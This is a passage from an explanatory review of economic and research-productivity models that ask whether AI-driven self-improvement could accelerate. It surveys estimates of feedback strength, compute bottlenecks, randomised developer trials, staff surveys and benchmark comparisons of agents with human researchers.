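Bottlenecks are one reason the elasticity of new ideas to capability falls. If AI systems can write code and run experiments but people still have to choose which experiments are worth running, the first increase in AI labour may help a great deal, but further increases leave more and more results waiting for the same few people. A shortage of compute for experiments has the same effect. Data could become a bottleneck too, though there is some evidence that most past algorithmic progress let developers get more from the data they had.

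Some research is also hard to divide up. An experiment may depend on the result of an earlier one, and a thousand researchers can't shorten that sequence much more than a hundred can. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard models for keeping λ constant however many researchers there are. In these models, going from 100 to 200 researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 100 million to 200 million. Past data come from much smaller research workforces than automation could create, so they don't show whether λ would stay the same at that scale. The essay still describes a technological explosion after automation as probable.

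Even without a shortage of any input, AI may improve some parts of model development and not others. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and that their compute costs add up. If the efficiencies of the two are *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>.

Let both efficiencies start at 2, which makes the overall efficiency 1, and suppose that AI improves only the second.

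| *A*<sub>2</sub> | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% in *A*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0% |

The last column is the second process's share of total compute cost. As that share shrinks, further gains in the second process contribute less to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the first process. This limit applied from the start to AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini.

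A spurt of progress can end sooner when there is little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may improve by as much again. Forecasters who see AI produce a large efficiency gain therefore need to know what kind of gain it was. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running models, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

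*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the exhaustion of a whole research approach similarly. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the ratio is above 1, an extra gain in capability leads to a larger extra gain in the next generation of systems, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

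In Burtsev's reference case, capability *x* runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and difficulty rises at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*). With a constant feedback strength of 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when *x* reaches one third. After that, the loop dampens gains instead of amplifying them. A new approach could move the limit and start the process again. Burtsev uses such cases to show how the mechanism works and attaches no dates to them.

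### Delays and shared progress

The speed of an acceleration depends on both the reproduction number and how long it takes one discovery to help with the next. The discovery has to go into a new model, which then has to pass its tests and reach the researchers. Burtsev shows that however much research a company does, its extra gains can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each such cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the gains grow by at most 50 per cent a year if a cycle takes a year, and by at most 125 per cent if it takes six months. Once research is very fast, shortening the cycle helps more than adding researchers.

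A system whose reproduction number has just passed 1 amplifies its gains so slowly that its progress looks ordinary. But a company that doubles its spending can speed up sharply while the number stays below 1, because in Burtsev's basic model more money or staff raises the pace of progress without changing the number. The slope of a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether the number is above 1. To estimate the number, forecasters would have to measure how much each generation of models adds to the research behind the next, and how much harder that research has become.

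The matrix from the two-field example also applies to companies. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's publications, products and departing staff. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1. If secrecy halved what they learn from each other, that number would fall to 0.9. An estimate of the feedback inside one company may therefore understate the feedback in the industry.

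### Narrow and broad capabilities

Another version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. In this version, only narrow capability helps to find better algorithms, so the test for whether algorithmic efficiency is accelerating does not involve broad capability.

For broad capability to accelerate too, the proportion of each gain in algorithmic efficiency that passes through to it must not fall too quickly. If the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, every 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent. If the same rise also reduces the pass-through by 0.3 per cent, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 0.1 per cent, so progress in the rest of the economy's work slows even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

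This could happen if larger training runs were enough to make models better than people at optimising code, but other work required data that developers could not easily collect. The split is a simplification, because much of mathematics and software engineering is as easy to check as algorithm design and could speed up along with it. Skills learned there may also eventually carry over to other work. If so, the pass-through need not fall.

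### Weak links and the case for an explosion

Economists who expect slower change mostly emphasise bottlenecks in the economy as a whole. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that whatever is essential yet hard to improve may limit growth, however good we become at everything else. They call this the "cost disease" insight of the economist William Baumol. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

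Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines suddenly did a given set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. Let *s* be those tasks' present share of GDP, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Gain at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
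|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and the tasks that machines can't do limit total output. At σ = 1 the gain becomes infinite, even if the automated tasks are a tiny part of the economy. The conclusion thus depends heavily on how well abundant thinking can replace scarce physical work, which is harder to know for an economy with far more thinking than any before it.

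History offers some support for the weak-link view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived in that time, and computing power has become about 100 million times cheaper since 1970. Some of these technologies automated parts of research, yet none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. But people still did the rest of the research.

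Jones and Tonetti also model the feedback, in which automation produces more ideas and ideas make more tasks worth automating. In one calibration, machines improve relative to people at the pace of the American private business sector. The overall strength of the feedback is 0.95, just below the threshold for an explosion, and economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the strength is 2.06, and growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income in this case becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

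Even the second explosion takes longer than the strength of its feedback would suggest. A simple equation with the same feedback and the same initial growth of 4.2 per cent a year would reach infinity in 23 years. The full model takes about 40 because it explodes only once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone, so the large gains come late.

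These dates rest on uncertain measurements. To find out how much of each industry was automated in past decades, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. The speed of automation is a separate point of dispute. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones and Tonetti in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than they do. The reply therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest Jones and Tonetti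 scenario it discusses.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that the hardest step in the software loop is already complete. Jones and Tonetti instead let automation spread task by task at a pace they derive from the past. Neither result shows when AI will be able to do all of software research.

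The two sides also measure different things. Tasks such as nursing and construction can hold back GDP without holding back the search for better training algorithms, which needs few of the economy's tasks. Slow economic growth would reduce the revenue available for chips, but the algorithm loop could still accelerate for a time. That loop has its own weak links, as in Jones's example, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI systems learn to make such decisions, capability in fields where results can be checked could rise very quickly while national income grew only slightly faster than before.

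## Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Researchers need to estimate the elasticities in these models to find out whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Most of the data belong to private companies, so the estimates draw on other kinds of software, business databases and the few figures that companies publish. For the algorithm loop, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the test to a product of three terms: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1.

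### The return to research

The return to research, *r* in the previous section, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown steadily for a long time, a researcher can estimate *r* by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort.

This shortcut fails if growth hasn't yet settled at its long-run rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measuring effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives a return of 2.4. When they fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements, the return was only 0.83. At that return, the growth in testing could support efficiency growth of about 19 per cent a year in the long run, far less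 than the 55 per cent observed.

The table gives their estimates for six fields. The 90 per cent ranges for chess and American productivity are approximate, since they assume normally distributed errors.

| Field | Return to research | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
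| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| American productivity | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |

Four of the six ranges include 1. For the first four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of published authors, so their starting assumptions influence the results. In the American figures, which come from Bloom and colleagues, productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the researchers had no effect.

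Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the return for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. They started from the estimate for computer vision and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, but the same shortcut overstated the return for chess threefold. They also argue that measures of training efficiency miss new abilities and later refinements such as fine-tuning, and that including either might double the return. These adjustments are judgements, and all of them raise the estimate.

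Software could still improve very quickly for a year if the return were below 1. In Eth and Davidson's model, AI systems do all the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. With a return of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

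### Whether labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution between AI labour and compute, σ, determines how much extra AI labour helps when compute is scarce. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, the available compute caps research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself only if φ, the elasticity of new ideas to existing ones, is above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, so they regard σ as crucial.

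Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts where available and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They took training compute from Epoch AI and assumed that research compute was always a third as large, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

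In the first specification of how companies responded to prices, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more research compute per employee. This puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute one for the other.

The second specification uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, an experiment near the frontier needs more compute, so Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to get the number of these experiments a company could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

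The specifications disagree because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so many more calculations that compute took a growing share of their spending, which is a sign that compute easily substitutes for labor. But training runs grew faster than calculations became cheaper, so the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

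The data can't settle which specification is right. The assumed one-third ratio is a particular problem for the second, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant by definition. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. The ratio's level is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the level would cancel out of the calculation, unlike a change in the ratio over the decade.

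Neither result changed much when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make compute a bottleneck in both specifications.

The strength of the feedback therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI systems became better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, they could ease the bottleneck even under the second specification.

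### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments reveal least about methods whose benefits grow with scale, and these may account for most past progress. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some innovations add less when others are already in place.

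The gains were larger in bigger models. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied the gain by 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale multiplied it by another 2.6.

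These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. The two factors still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25 per cent.

If gains depend on scale, the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a later improvement. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale. A forecaster using an old baseline could therefore measure rapid progress even when new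 models are no more efficient than recent ones.

This is a problem for estimates of the return to research, because the test for self-sustaining acceleration assumes fixed compute, while the historical growth rates come from a period when compute grew enormously. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find efficiency gains much harder to achieve than those rates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another possible cause, which is that developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, developers would have reason to look for other methods, though how many they would find can't be estimated from the historical data.

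### The 15 per cent threshold

Despite these doubts, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the whole loop. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have about tripled each year. To estimate how capability responds to compute, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with training compute. They define capability as the exponential of the score, so one ECI point is one logarithmic unit, and find an elasticity of about 6.5. A 1 per cent rise in effective compute therefore adds about 0.065 points to the score, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

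Gaining one point through better algorithms therefore takes about 15 per cent (1/6.5) more algorithmic efficiency. (The percentages in this calculation are logarithmic, so 15 per cent is an ordinary increase of about 17 per cent.) With a return of 1, that efficiency gain takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can sustain an acceleration if each new point itself adds more than 15 per cent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research over 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

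The feedback observed so far is below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold labour uplift, which is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent, per point. The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Reaching the threshold of 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

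Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. That figure also covers only labour, whereas research effort includes compute. If staff account for a third of research spending, and labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold labour uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress. Some cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover all stages of development. The table shows what each estimate implies if research effort triples every year and the elasticity is 6.5.

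| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, value used in the calibration | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

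In the last row, an average of 9 per cent would be enough for the loop to sustain an acceleration. The conclusion that it can't yet do so therefore depends on the more moderate estimates of algorithmic progress.

The gain per point may also be rising, which an average would not show. If it rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, the uplift would be only 1.4-fold after eight points and fourfold after all 16. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the latest point would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain probably is rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models could do useful research work.

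### A test with two conditions

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways in which AI can speed up its own development. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

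Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its logarithmic growth rate, 0.92 a year, by that of staff at AI companies, 0.86, which gives 1.07. The estimate for capability combines growth in METR's time horizon with the time people need for METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the growth due to larger training runs, Tadepalli obtains a return of 3.45 for capability.

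Both figures have wide margins of error. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws, which is a firmer result. The model does not account for shortages of compute for experiments or training. If Whitfill and Wu's second specification is closer to the truth, acceleration is less likely than the simulations suggest.

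### Davidson's revision of November 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026) used this estimate to reconsider each stage of the loop in *Updates from METR report*.

The largest change is in how much research labour Davidson thinks a gain in ECI provides. The estimate is now much higher, because AI labour at Anthropic grew quickly while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.

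Davidson only slightly revised the estimate of how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster, which is evidence against the extreme view that labour barely helps without more compute. The speed-up is compatible with a more moderate view, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace. It also doesn't show whether new algorithms would keep arriving if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

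Davidson also slightly raised the estimate of how much capability a given research effort produces. Part of the speed-up seems to have had causes other than AI, so progress may have been easier than expected. Someone who doubts that AI added much labour should raise the estimate further, unless faster growth in hiring or experimental compute explains the speed-up.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". The revision contains no new figure for the loop as a whole. It suggests the gain per ECI point is now above the 9 per cent average but doesn't establish that it has passed 15 per cent.

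### Data that would narrow the estimates

Better figures for efficiency growth would reduce the uncertainty most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this input exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates by itself, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Outsiders have few reliable figures for the training compute of models released since 2024, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish them. They also want efficiency estimates at several scales, which would show how much the gains depend on larger training runs.

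*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. It recommends reporting this fall separately for training and running models. Companies could partly calculate these figures from existing results, but accurate figures might require training extra models. This metric also wouldn't distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or larger scale.

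Research effort is hard to measure without knowing how companies divide their budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. The split matters because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. Even at 30 per cent, a point would add 15 per cent to research effort only if running AI systems made up about half of research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share we can't tell how close the company is to half.

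Three of Chan and colleagues' metrics would fill much of this gap: how compute is divided between activities, compute's share of research spending, and the number of researchers in each team. They think companies could track all three relatively easily. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so governments could collect the two compute metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Headcount is harder to interpret because it might fall as AI takes over research, but could also rise while the tasks that still need people slow everything else down.

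The best evidence on how well labour and compute substitute for each other would come from an experiment in which a company randomly gave its teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, that would favour a σ near zero over one of 2.58.

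## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up research work

Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold labour uplift from a staff poll and thought it too high. A randomised trial gives firmer evidence because it compares similar work done with and without AI instead of relying on people's estimates of the difference. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, with AI tools that are long out of date.

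### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and features, each about two hours' work. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

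The developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise these counts even when developers get no more done, for example if it writes longer code or if developers split a job into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they specifically misjudged the effect of AI.

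Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may already have helped a lot at the time of the study.

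METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks when they used AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were dropping out of the trial.

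More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer holds back that last task, the trial will show no speedup, even though AI would cut the time for all ten from 38 hours to 20.

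Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made task times hard to measure. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence about how much the effect has grown, but still concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up meaningfully. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of the developers keenest on AI would refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks.

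### Self-reported gains

Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies, but the answers depend on what people are asked to estimate. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked how many times more valuable AI made their work, using three different wordings, and got medians between 1.4 and 2.

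The time AI saves and the value it adds can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But without AI they would never have built the website, and it may add little to the value of their work. METR regards value as the better guide to how much AI speeds up AI research, though people find it harder to estimate.

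Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents retrospectively estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold, close to what the developers in the first trial believed while AI was slowing them down. METR's own staff, many of whom knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

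The fourfold figure appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety that accompanied the model. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude cases like the website, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still include work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

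METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The later poll was much larger, but a larger sample doesn't correct the error if respondents all tend to overestimate. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value their colleagues produce.

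Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a literal fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would do as well as it does with AI if its technical staff lost all access to AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. The author would expect advanced AI much sooner if this were true, but finds it unclear whether Anthropic meant anything so strong.

### Tests of research ability

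Researchers can also compare models' results on research problems with people's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Passing a benchmark can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

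In April 2026, Anthropic tried a more open-ended problem, namely how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

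To test judgement, Anthropic identified 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 at which the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

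Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which gives the models an advantage. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten led to a detour and the rest were like this second set, a model with Mythos Preview's score would win about 24 per cent overall. The test is therefore better for comparing models with each other than with people. Anthropic still judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers before releasing it.

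In July, METR (2026) put the costs of people and agents on the same scale, which none of these tests does. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better on smaller budgets and people do better on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

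METR estimated that a further 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. This cost hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's model, a roughly constant cost corresponds to a φ of about 1, the threshold for self-sustaining growth, but METR considers the evidence weak and doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

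METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 per cent faster, whereas people would have made it about 4 per cent faster for $10,000.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The horizon also depends heavily on what people would have to spend for each 1 per cent improvement. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400.

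Some features of the test work against the agents. Wasteful experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and earlier AI systems had already found some of the improvements in the starting code. METR also tested the agents working alone, so the results don't show how much the agents could help a human contestant.

### When the easy gains run out

Even if an agent can outdo a person for $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

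Let *q* be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. For each unit of money, people find remaining improvements at rate *h*, and the agent finds those within its reach at a faster rate *a*. After spending *x* on people and *y* on the agent, the share still to be found is

*q*e<sup>−*hx* − *ay*</sup> + (1 − *q*)e<sup>−*hx*</sup>.

The table uses invented values: *q* is 0.3, *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 1, with money in units of $10,000.

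| Budget | Improvements that people find alone | Improvements that the agent finds alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $30,000 | 26% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 30% |

The agent and people are level at about $34,000 of spending, the expenditure horizon. With another $34,000, the agent would find only 1 per cent more of the improvements, while people would find a further 20 per cent. The best plan is to switch from the agent to people after about $13,500, when people start to find more per extra dollar. By then the agent has found improvements that would have cost about $25,000 in human labour. This saves about $12,000, much less than the horizon suggests.

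Most growth models treat AI either as a multiplier on human research or as extra researchers, so a better AI model permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, each new AI model causes a one-time jump, and progress then returns to the human pace until an AI model with a longer reach arrives. Frequent releases could make these jumps look smooth.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 the agents could do the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem. That month the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training code for a small model. It tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together reduced training time by about 11 per cent. Most of the changes Karpathy described were small adjustments. By contrast, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had invented Muon, a new method for updating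 a model during training. Muon cut training time by 21 per cent, and several other developers have since used it to train much larger models.

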